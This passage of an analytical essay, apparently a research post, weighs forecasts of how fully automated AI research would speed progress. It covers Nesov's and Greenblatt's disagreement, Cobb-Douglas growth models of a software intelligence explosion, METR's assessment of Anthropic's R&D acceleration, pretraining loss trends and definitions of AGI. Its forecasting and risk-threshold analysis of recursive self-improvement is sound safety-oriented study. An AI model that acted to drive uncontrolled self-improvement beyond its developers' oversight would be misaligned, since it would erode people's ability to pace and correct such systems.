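Formal checking is only part of the explanation. When OpenAI released the results in October, only 42 per cent had complete Lean proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers and repaired 14 others, so the unchecked ones contain some errors, but most of them held up at least that long. The company's earlier success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad did not depend on proof checkers either. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. If training can produce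 deep skill on such tasks, it may do so in other subjects where experts can judge an argument but no program can.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had settled two questions connected with the search for a theory of quantum gravity. This extends the evidence slightly beyond pure mathematics, but a model can still work on these problems in theoretical physics by calculation and argument, without building anything or waiting for a measurement.

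AI research differs from mathematics because most of its ideas need experiments. A proof is finished when every step is correct, but a promising learning method may fail for reasons that show up only in a large training run. In the illustrative example, a month of experiments per step cuts the speedup from 400 times to 13 times, even if the model needs no new skills. In November, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of short research tasks, although its models had already solved mathematics problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades. These results come from different models and kinds of test, but they suggest that skill in mathematics does not carry over fully to AI research.

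Open problems also come with a precise question, but someone who wants to invent a better way for AI to learn has to decide what "better" means, which failures matter, and which small experiment would be informative. Models have had far less practice at this than at proving theorems, and the autumn's results provide little evidence about whether becoming good at it would take new generations of models.

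Some of the results concern operations that AI training uses. Aaronson's list of OpenAI's October results includes a method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), the operation that makes up most of the calculation in a language model. For tables with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows as n^2.25, compared with about n^2.37 for the best earlier method. This may not shorten any training run, because theoretical methods of this kind often become faster than ordinary ones only for tables too large to occur in practice. Another result on the list improves the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, by a factor too small to make a difference on any real computer.

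To build on an earlier discovery, somebody also has to understand it. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes three later discoveries as raw research data and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. If humans alone could understand such discoveries, their learning speed would limit the discoveries that followed.

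Moshkovitz's reading of the paper suggests that models can do part of it. She asked Astra, OpenAI's released model, for the main guarantees that the new code provides, and it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. OpenAI had published the paper that day, so Astra had almost certainly not trained on it and learned the construction from its context instead. Extracting the claims is easier than using the code to prove something new. If a model with fixed weights can also use the code in new proofs, research of this kind can continue from one invention to the next without waiting for a successor.

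## Whether automated model building speeds up AI progress

If models can go from one invention to the next without waiting for a successor, AI that does all the research should also do it faster. In the last step of his argument, Nesov denies that automating research has to speed it up. Other forecasters expect anything from a moderate to an explosive speedup, and some measurements have been available since autumn 2026 to compare with the forecasts.

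### Four forecasts

Nesov expects automated researchers to run out of the easy discoveries that growing computing power allows, and then be slowed by the wait for new deep skills. He grants that models able to build their successors would open new markets, whose revenue would keep computing power growing a little longer. He thinks that by 2030 a company could run a model with 2,500 trillion weights, 100 trillion of them active at a time, at GPT-4.5's 2025 cost per token, although enough computing power to pretrain it might arrive somewhat later. He doubts that size alone would take even this model, built with current methods, very far beyond the level of a human genius.

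Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI does more and more of the work of building AI but some of the gain is lost to friction in each round. There are good reasons to hold this view. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, they compete for the same processors, and a change that helps a small model may fail in a large one. People still decide who gets the processors. An earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, describes AI companies as "still a very human problem" and says competition between them was probably the biggest cause of progress in 2025. Faster coding does little to speed up the human part of the process.

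Ryan Greenblatt expects automating AI research to speed up progress a lot, even without a "software-only singularity." He uses that term for progress that keeps accelerating after full automation, through better algorithms, for long enough to fit at least four years of progress into one. Otherwise, he expects a one-time gain when AI takes over from human researchers, and he thinks each addition to computing power would then be worth more than it is now. As an example, he gives a run of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, that narrowly misses a singularity. In that run, AI makes a little over two years of progress in the year after full automation, enough to go from automated AI research to AI that beats the top human experts at virtually everything a person can do remotely. Greenblatt adds that earlier models will already have made many of the easy discoveries by then. When he adjusted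 a growth model for this and used his own guesses for the other inputs, it gave about 2.5 years of progress in the first year.

Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's study, goes furthest and considers a software intelligence explosion possible.

Greenblatt told Nesov that he seemed to be describing a world in which AI automates perhaps 98 per cent, rather than all, of AI research. The models in Nesov's account can do nearly everything within the current approach but generally cannot find a new one. Greenblatt doubted that these two abilities are so separate. Similarly, he expects AI that can do the whole job of a research engineer to be at least passable at most other software jobs.

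Nesov answered that he did mean full automation. In his view, no step needs a person, but steps that need new deep skills can take as long as they would take people, or longer. This is coherent, but for automation to bring no speedup, the slow steps would have to fill nearly all of today's research time already, or take models longer than they take people. If only 2 per cent of that time could not be shortened and everything else became instantaneous, research would be 50 times as fast.

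### A growth model with automated researchers

A commenter on Greenblatt's post estimated the speedup with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists use for two inputs that jointly produce something. Here the inputs are research labour L and computing power for experiments E:

research input = L^α · E^β, with α + β = 1

If labour grows by 1 per cent, research input grows by about α per cent. Let S be the level of a company's software, meaning how much AI ability it gets from a given amount of hardware. The number r says how many times S doubles when research input doubles once, so a low r means that good ideas are getting harder to find. With g for growth rates, steady growth satisfies

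g_S = r(α·g_L + β·g_E)

The commenter assumes that labour and computing power grow equally fast today, which makes g_S equal to r·g_E. Once AI does the research, every improvement in software also improves the workforce. More computing power adds to the workforce in two ways, because a company can run more copies and can also train smarter models. The commenter therefore counts each doubling of computing power as two doublings of labour:

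g_L = 2g_E + g_S

Substituting this into the equation for g_S and solving gives

g_S = r(2α + β)·g_E / (1 − αr)

The factor 1/(1 − αr) comes from the feedback between software and labour. If software doubles once, labour doubles once, which leads to αr further doublings of software. Those lead to another (αr)², and so on. For αr = 2/3 the sum is 1 + 0.67 + 0.44 + …, which approaches 3. The commenter weights labour and computing power equally, so α and β are both one half, and then compares the new growth rate with today's. The last row of the table extends the calculation to stronger feedback.

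| αr | Feedback factor | Software progress, compared with today | All AI progress, if software and hardware now contribute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 | 4.5 times | 2.75 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 times | 8 times |

If αr reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and software progress accelerates even with a constant number of chips, which is the software intelligence explosion. Greenblatt states the condition as r above 1, but his r already includes the weight of labour. The table shows why small disagreements about the inputs lead to such different forecasts. Going from 0.67 to 0.9 turns a fairly ordinary speedup into one that would be hard to tell from an explosion for the first few years.

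The estimated speedup is probably too small because of an assumption about how much new staff contribute. Greenblatt estimates that companies have increased their computing power about fourfold each year and their staff threefold. But new employees are on average less suited to the work, need time to learn it, and get in each other's way, so he treats the extra staff as equivalent to no more than a 1.3-fold increase in everyone's speed. If labour contributes that little today, replacing it with AI would speed up progress more. With αr at 0.67, software progress would be about 7.6 times as fast as now instead of 4.5 times.

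### Adding slow learning to the model

These equations assume no learning delay, so the workforce improves as soon as the software does. The simplest correction is to make each improvement wait for the next model generation, which delays the speedup without reducing its final size. With αr at 0.67, and with the other benefits of automation arriving immediately, software progress would be about 2.2 times as fast as today after one generation, 2.9 after two, 3.5 after three and 4.2 after six, and would still end up at 4.5. At four months per generation, six generations take two years, which is too short a delay to make much difference to Nesov's claim.

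His objection has to be that the formula itself is wrong. In a Cobb-Douglas function, more labour always helps, and a company that is short of one input can always make up for it with enough of the other. But extra copies of a model can't make up for a deep skill it lacks, because every copy lacks it too. Suppose half of today's research time goes to work that becomes 4.5 times as fast, and half to steps that don't speed up. If each piece of fast work has to wait for a slow step, the whole process becomes about 1.6 times as fast (1/(0.5/4.5 + 0.5)). If the two kinds of research proceed separately and contribute equally, it becomes 2.75 times as fast. The second figure looks closer to the truth, at least while easy improvements remain, because so much useful AI research seems to consist of separate improvements to data, training and software.

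The equations can also produce something like Nesov's forecast without slow learning. If r fell from 4/3 to 1/2 because the easy discoveries had run out, software would improve at only three quarters of today's pace, even with a fully automated workforce. Slower growth in computing power has a similar effect, since g_S is proportional to g_E. If computing power grew by 36 per cent a year instead of fourfold, the 4.5-fold speedup would disappear.

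Greenblatt acknowledges that computing power may well be growing more slowly by the time AI automates research, so part of his dispute with Nesov is about which baseline to use. In the example with 36 per cent growth, AI makes progress no faster than people and AI do together today, but 4.5 times as fast as people would with the same chips. Nesov could therefore be right that progress doesn't accelerate even if Greenblatt is right that automation makes a large difference. To dispute that difference as well, Nesov has to rely on his argument about the slow steps.

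### How many chips there can be

Growth in computing power depends on physical equipment that better software cannot quickly replace. Advanced chips require lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Nesov estimates that producing a gigawatt's worth of AI chips each year takes about 3.5 of these machines. At that rate, 700 machines could produce about 200 gigawatts' worth a year.

That is far more computing power than the one gigawatt for three months assumed in his estimate of a billion training tasks, but it does not allow a fourfold increase every year for long. A company that started with 5 gigawatts would need 20 after one year, 80 after two and 320 after three. The last step alone would take 240 gigawatts of new chips, more than all 700 machines could supply. More efficient chips would raise the limit a little, but phones and ordinary computers need chips from the same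 machines, and several AI companies would be competing for the rest. Rapid growth could therefore end within a few years, as Nesov expects, even if money were no obstacle.

The explosion Forethought describes doesn't need more chips, but a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once. The counterargument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware. In the growth model, software would then improve both inputs, and the condition for an explosion would be r(α + β) > 1, or simply r > 1. With r at 4/3, as in the commenter's example, progress would explode.

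This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because researchers mostly estimate r from past progress, when experiments were also getting cheaper. If the equations include that past effect, the same history gives an r of 0.8 instead of 1.33. The loop then dies out again, and the speedup is still 4.5 times. Cheaper experiments therefore support an explosion only if automation makes them more useful than they have been. It might, because automated researchers, which don't tire, can get more out of many small experiments than people can. But some questions about large models can be answered only at large scale, and improvements that make a given experiment cheaper also give companies a reason to train bigger models, which need bigger experiments.

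### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forethought recommends that companies watch for early signs of an explosion before they automate AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to look for such signs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

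Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then. METR gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

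Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear instructions and results. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company's own estimate was similar. It said in its August report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but Brinsa writes that the confidential version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning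 threshold.

A doubling is more than the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, expected in 2026. It is also more than one would expect from Nesov's baseline, and it came when Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. But Nesov allows for a temporary speedup, and both he and Greenblatt would expect one year of fast progress while computing power is growing rapidly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the idea that the easy discoveries are about to run out, although we can infer little from it about 2030.

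Poll results also fit Lambert's description fairly well. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but that the company's models improved only twice as fast. People are bad at judging such things, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Some of the difference must still be real, because an employee who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day has to wait just as long for the processors to run it, and may find that the idea doesn't work.

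Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, illustrates how the loss can arise with a calculation. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. A Cobb-Douglas function in which coding is half of the job gives a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, a researcher's output is only one input to progress, so the language models would improve by less than a factor of 2.83.

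### What caused the acceleration

METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though they thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

That leaves the computing power used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

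labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles researchers' productivity and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain (measured in logarithms). Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by 0.55 reduces the share due to AI's own work to about 44 per cent.

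Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts, so the exact split is uncertain. It also seems odd to give AI no credit for experiments that nobody would have had time to set up without it. But the argument shows how an acceleration can depend on AI and still be temporary. A company can move processors from other work to experiments only until it has none left to move, and then it has to buy more.

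Hiring is another factor, and Brinsa reports that one researcher considered it probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) adds that reinforcement learning now takes up so much of training computing power that its share may be impossible to double again. dprkay also replotted METR's data and found that an alternative pattern fit quite well, with a single large jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. In that case the acceleration would be smaller than METR's headline figure suggests, though still substantial.

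*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) raises a more basic objection. Scores for the best models from all companies began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Nobody credited it to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Scores for Anthropic's models did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning models a year later. If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI's progress should have accelerated a second time, since its researchers also have coding agents.

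Epoch AI's study of the 2024 acceleration supports part of this. The acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with models that reason at length. It did not appear in an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of task, so progress seems to have accelerated where models got more practice, as Nesov's account would predict. But a company can benefit only once from starting large-scale reinforcement learning, so the objection would explain a faster pace from late 2025 better than an acceleration that continues through 2026. METR's data from unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

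### What falling pretraining loss shows

OpenAI's second acceleration may have come in pretraining. The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

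In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that the models gave the right token typically rose by 2 per cent a year at the earlier rate and by 17 per cent a year at the later one.

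Automated production of RLVR tasks cannot explain this directly, because OpenAI measured base models. Steady growth in computing power does not explain it either, because each tenfold increase normally removes a similar fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss should fall more and more slowly. Either OpenAI began to put much more computing power into pretraining, or it found better data or training methods.

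gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that the first explanation and two years of ordinary human research may be enough. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once the company had solved its problems with pretraining, it could apply all of that research together with computing power it had not been able to use before. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for a large training run of three or four months.

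Mowshowitz (2026) describes the same pattern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. (If so, GPT-5.3-Codex probably did not share a pretraining run with GPT-5.2, as Nesov had inferred.) A rough calculation shows how much a backlog could account for. At the rates Cotra and Denain give, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after. Spread evenly over the whole period, this is about 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate. On this reading, the loss fell unusually slowly before 2026 and has been catching up since, and the fall should slow as OpenAI uses up the backlog.

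The measurement also has problems. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. The sample also consists of code, so a model pretrained on more code would do better on it without being better in general. None of these problems seems likely to produce a sevenfold change in slope by itself, but they make the exact figure doubtful.

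A lower loss does not translate directly into greater ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Loss also seems able to improve faster without a matching change in ability, since OpenAI's recent models broke the trend in loss but not in two such indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A better base model might then gain less from reasoning at length than its predecessors did. The capability indexes alone would not have revealed a second acceleration at OpenAI, and nostalgebraist's objection remains open.

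Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, shows that Anthropic's loss has been falling too, but warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for Nesov's argument, because he thinks deep skills come from reinforcement learning.

We could learn more about learning methods from loss if companies also published how much computing power they used to train each model. If the new models lay on the same curve of loss against computing power as the old ones, the acceleration would come from spending and would end when the supply of chips stopped growing so fast. If the new models had lower loss than the old curve predicts for the same computing power, OpenAI would have found better data or methods. Nesov's prosaic process can supply better data. A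 new architecture or optimiser would go beyond that process, at least in its strict sense, which keeps both fixed, but would only shorten the wait for a successor, not remove it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of discoveries about training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with help from AI. Nesov's forecast could still be right if the burst were short. It would probably be wrong if the discoveries continued after computing power had stopped growing quickly, because that would mean r had stayed high and the slow steps were not holding back research.

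## Whether a self-building process is AGI

People who expect the same pace of progress can still disagree about whether it amounts to AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

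Huang and Brockman were talking about a released model. Nesov applies the term "AGI" to the automated process that builds one language model after another, and he does not think any single model has to be an AGI. He describes such self-building AIs as "AGI in the same sense as humanity", meaning that they could eventually cause a takeoff but might take a long time to do so.

### The argument

Nesov does not set his reasoning out formally, but it comes to this:

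1. A system is an AGI if it can learn to do any intellectual work that people can do.
2. An automated process that builds language models can learn any such work, by training a successor that can do it.
3. Whatever the successors learn, the process has learned.
4. A general learner is still general if it learns slowly.
5. The process is therefore an AGI, even if none of its models is.

The second premise depends on whether models can make good graders for every subject, which is doubtful for sales or politics. Nesov is fairly confident about the rest of the premise. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Sparks of RSI?* that RLVR is probably sufficient for the deep skills an AGI needs, because it had produced gold-medal mathematics even in relatively small models. The third and fourth premises can be disputed even if RLVR works perfectly.

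The comparison with humanity makes both of them sound reasonable. Humanity took thousands of years to get from counting to calculus, and no one could have done it alone. It also has to teach each generation almost from nothing, much as a company trains a new model from random weights. But individual people are general learners too, since every healthy child can learn carpentry or algebra. Nesov thinks a finished language model cannot pick up a deep skill, so in his process only the whole would be a general learner.

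### Whether a process can be intelligent

People already credit groups with abilities that no member has. A research institution, for example, can solve problems that no polymath could solve alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not generally intelligent by themselves. In its example of producing a financial report, one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses the trends, and the agent that assigned the work writes the summary.

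*Position* (2026) also argues that a system of agents is a more likely route to AGI than a single, ever larger model. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) counts the institutions and regulators around the models as part of the system. It draws on Stafford Beer's Viable System Model, a theory of management which holds that an organisation needs functions such as allocating resources, as well as people who do its front-line work well. A highly capable model may lack these functions.

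These arguments only partly support Nesov. A patchwork combines skills that its members already have, while his process gains skills that no member has yet by replacing one model with another. By the time the process has learned to check bridge designs, the model that kept making mistakes in those checks may no longer be in use. For the process to count as one learner, something other than the model has to persist. In an AI company, this would be the records, the training code, and the stock of tasks and graders.

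At present, the self-building process would include the company's staff, which makes calling it AGI trivial, since a company full of people can obviously learn what people can learn. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a collective an AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and gave people only narrow jobs. At OpenAI, by contrast, employees currently set the priorities and agents do well-defined jobs.

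Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He cites an experiment in which agents received research questions from papers that were not yet public and had to design, run and evaluate their own studies. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they did not change course when an approach was obviously failing. As long as people have to supply that judgement, describing the process without them credits the models with other people's work.

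Where we draw the boundary also affects what a result is evidence for. AGI Society gives the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal OpenAI model found the company's solution, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. This is good evidence for a claim about OpenAI's model-building process, which produced both models, but it does not show that Astra could have found the solution.

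### Whether speed matters to generality

A system can be general without being very good at anything. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general although they could barely write coherently. Nesov in effect treats learning speed the same way. A system that learns slowly can still be general, just as a student who takes three years to learn a subject that others master in one has still learned it.

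Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explicitly require speed only for superintelligence. They use AGI for a system about as intelligent as the median person. A superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and be perhaps ten times as fast. A slow process could therefore be an AGI in their sense but fall short of superintelligence only because it is slow.

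But slow learning can also narrow what a system can do, because some skills go out of date. One critic of the idea that a large stock of skills amounts to general intelligence cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar could beat a professional in a best-of-five match. But the critic argues that over a hundred games in a month, the professional would work out its habits and start winning, because the program could not learn from its losses.

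We can put rough numbers on this. If a skill loses half its value every h months and reaches the model L months late, the share of its value that remains is

2^(−L/h)

A skill that loses half its value every three months, such as tactics against opponents who adapt, keeps only a quarter of that value after a six-month delay. A branch of mathematics with a half-life of 50 years keeps more than 99 per cent over the same period. A slow learner is therefore general only across subjects that change more slowly than it learns. New facts are less of a problem, because a model can read them in its context.

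### Five definitions

Definitions of AGI and intelligence differ in what they measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic performance. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure intelligence by performance across many environments, while François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, measures it by how efficiently a system acquires skills. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade performance and generality separately. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a test of the main human cognitive abilities.

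No company has fully automated the process yet, so the last column says what would follow if one did.

| Definition | Released model of late 2026 | Fully automated process |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown to qualify | Not at first, but perhaps later |
| Legg and Hutter | Has a score, but there is no pass mark | The better candidate for a score |
| Chollet | Efficient with small skills, weak on deep ones | Broad but very inefficient |
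| Morris and colleagues | Borderline | Yes, if it has time to prepare |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, for lack of lasting memory | Only in part, because its memory is slow |

Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" could include a process or thousands of specialised models. Whether Astra qualifies is an open question. An EconoTimes article on its test scores (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for it on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. An automated process would qualify only once its models had learned enough jobs, because the ability to learn accountancy is not the same as the ability to do accounts. A company whose employees had trained the models for each job by hand would also qualify, since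 the definition does not specify how the skills must be acquired.

Legg and Hutter's score is, in the words of Genewein and colleagues, "the average performance of an agent across all computable tasks". For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect in it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

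The theory is still useful for deciding what to score. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is a learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, conclude that it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm, "not a trained LLM", and that the measure should be average performance over a lifetime. This supports Nesov's choice better than any of the other definitions does, although his process also includes writing the tasks and deciding what to train.

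The longer a learner's lifetime, the less a delay lowers its average score. A learner that scores zero for six months and full marks afterwards averages 50 per cent over one year and almost 99 per cent over 40. In the formal theory, the delay may not lower the score, because time is counted in turns and the environment, unlike customers and competitors, waits for the agent's next move.

*Position* quotes Chollet's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", which takes account of what a system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how hard it was to generalise. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this by putting a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test),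 which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that also preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the software, which shows that even an ordinary benchmark result depends on more than the model's weights. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with an adapter by December.

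AGI Society adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. A model with fixed weights can therefore learn small, unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. This is evidence against Nesov's view that models have only weak fluid intelligence outside the subjects they have practised, though the games are too short to require deep skill. Astra invented its own notation while it played, but Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) notes that the notation was lost after each task, so Astra's learning did not accumulate.

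By Chollet's standard, the process can learn more than the model but learns far less efficiently. Qwen3-4B needed about 350,000 attempts to master one family of Manufactoria puzzles, and a person would presumably need far fewer. The boundary matters here too, because the enormous amount of text a released model read in pretraining counts as prior knowledge for the model but as experience for the process.

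Genewein and colleagues equate their median-human standard with the level that Morris and colleagues call "Competent AGI". It is hard to say whether Astra reaches this level, because its ability depends so much on the reliability required. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for about 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. Morris and colleagues also count learning new skills among the abilities of a general system, and the self-building process is better at this than any one model.

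*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to all standards based on "human level" performance, because people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for the term to refer to anything definite. The objection matters for a process that can spend six months preparing its next model for a test. The process might do better than most people who take the test unprepared but worse than people who have also had six months to prepare.

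Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. Their test gives equal weight to ten abilities drawn from the theory of intelligence that grew out of Cattell's work. These include speed and storing new information in long-term memory, and GPT-5 scored zero on the memory ability. A self-building process stores what it learns in the weights of the next model. But an adult who learns a colleague's name on Monday knows it on Tuesday, while the process would have to rely on notes until the next model was ready, and notes are a limited substitute for learning.

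### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that none of this amounts to AGI unless the models learn on the job (Patel, 2025). People can learn from their work without rehearsing every piece of software they might need. If models will soon be able to do the same, Patel argues, AI companies have little reason to train them beforehand to use a web browser or build a financial model. He concludes that AGI is not close if models will not soon be able to learn this way.

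Patel defined AGI as the ability to automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs completely. He thought that no fixed set of skills could automate even one such job, because every job involves a hundred small tasks a day that depend on its particular circumstances and keep changing. He gave the example of a biologist who has to tell apart two similar kinds of cell on her slides, and argued that a company could not afford to train a model for every such task in every laboratory. He also thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability.

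His dilemma leaves out the case that Nesov describes, in which the company learns on the job but its models do not. In a LessWrong discussion of similar arguments, one participant described AI companies as pipelines that find a valuable skill their models lack, build training environments for it, and add those environments to the next big training run. That might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if no model ever learned as efficiently as a person. The companies are also automating the pipeline. The participant suggested that the resulting automated corporation could be considered an AGI that learns quite fast, perhaps faster than people.

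Mathematics is the best example of such speed. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. A year later they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Few people go from struggling with high-school problems to winning an Olympiad gold medal in a year, and hardly anyone ever solves a problem like Navier–Stokes. But mathematics is easy to grade, and AI companies have put a lot of money and effort into it.

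The reply also concerns a different kind of speed from the one Patel had in mind. Suppose a company trains its models in 1,000 new skills every six months. It gains a skill every four and a half hours on average, far faster than any person could. Yet a customer who needs one particular skill may still have to wait six months for it, while a new employee might pick it up in an afternoon. The company could be an excellent learner of skills that many customers share, because the average rate matters more for those, but it would be a poor learner of the biologist's slides, where the wait and the cost of training matter more. Whether it could reach Patel's 95 per cent depends on how much ordinary work requires skills that only one workplace needs.

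Patel has since changed his forecast but kept much of the objection. In November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor.

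Patel has changed his opinion of what narrow researchers can achieve. He now thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which models do well, because a new training method can be judged by measurable results and needs little new theory. Better learning algorithms also tend to work far beyond the task that prompted them. For example, researchers developed the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, for translation, but it is also good at generating text and images. Patel therefore expects models that cannot learn like humans to help create models that can. Nesov thinks this could happen at any time, but does not expect steady progress towards it.

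### Evolution, a university and a woman without new memories

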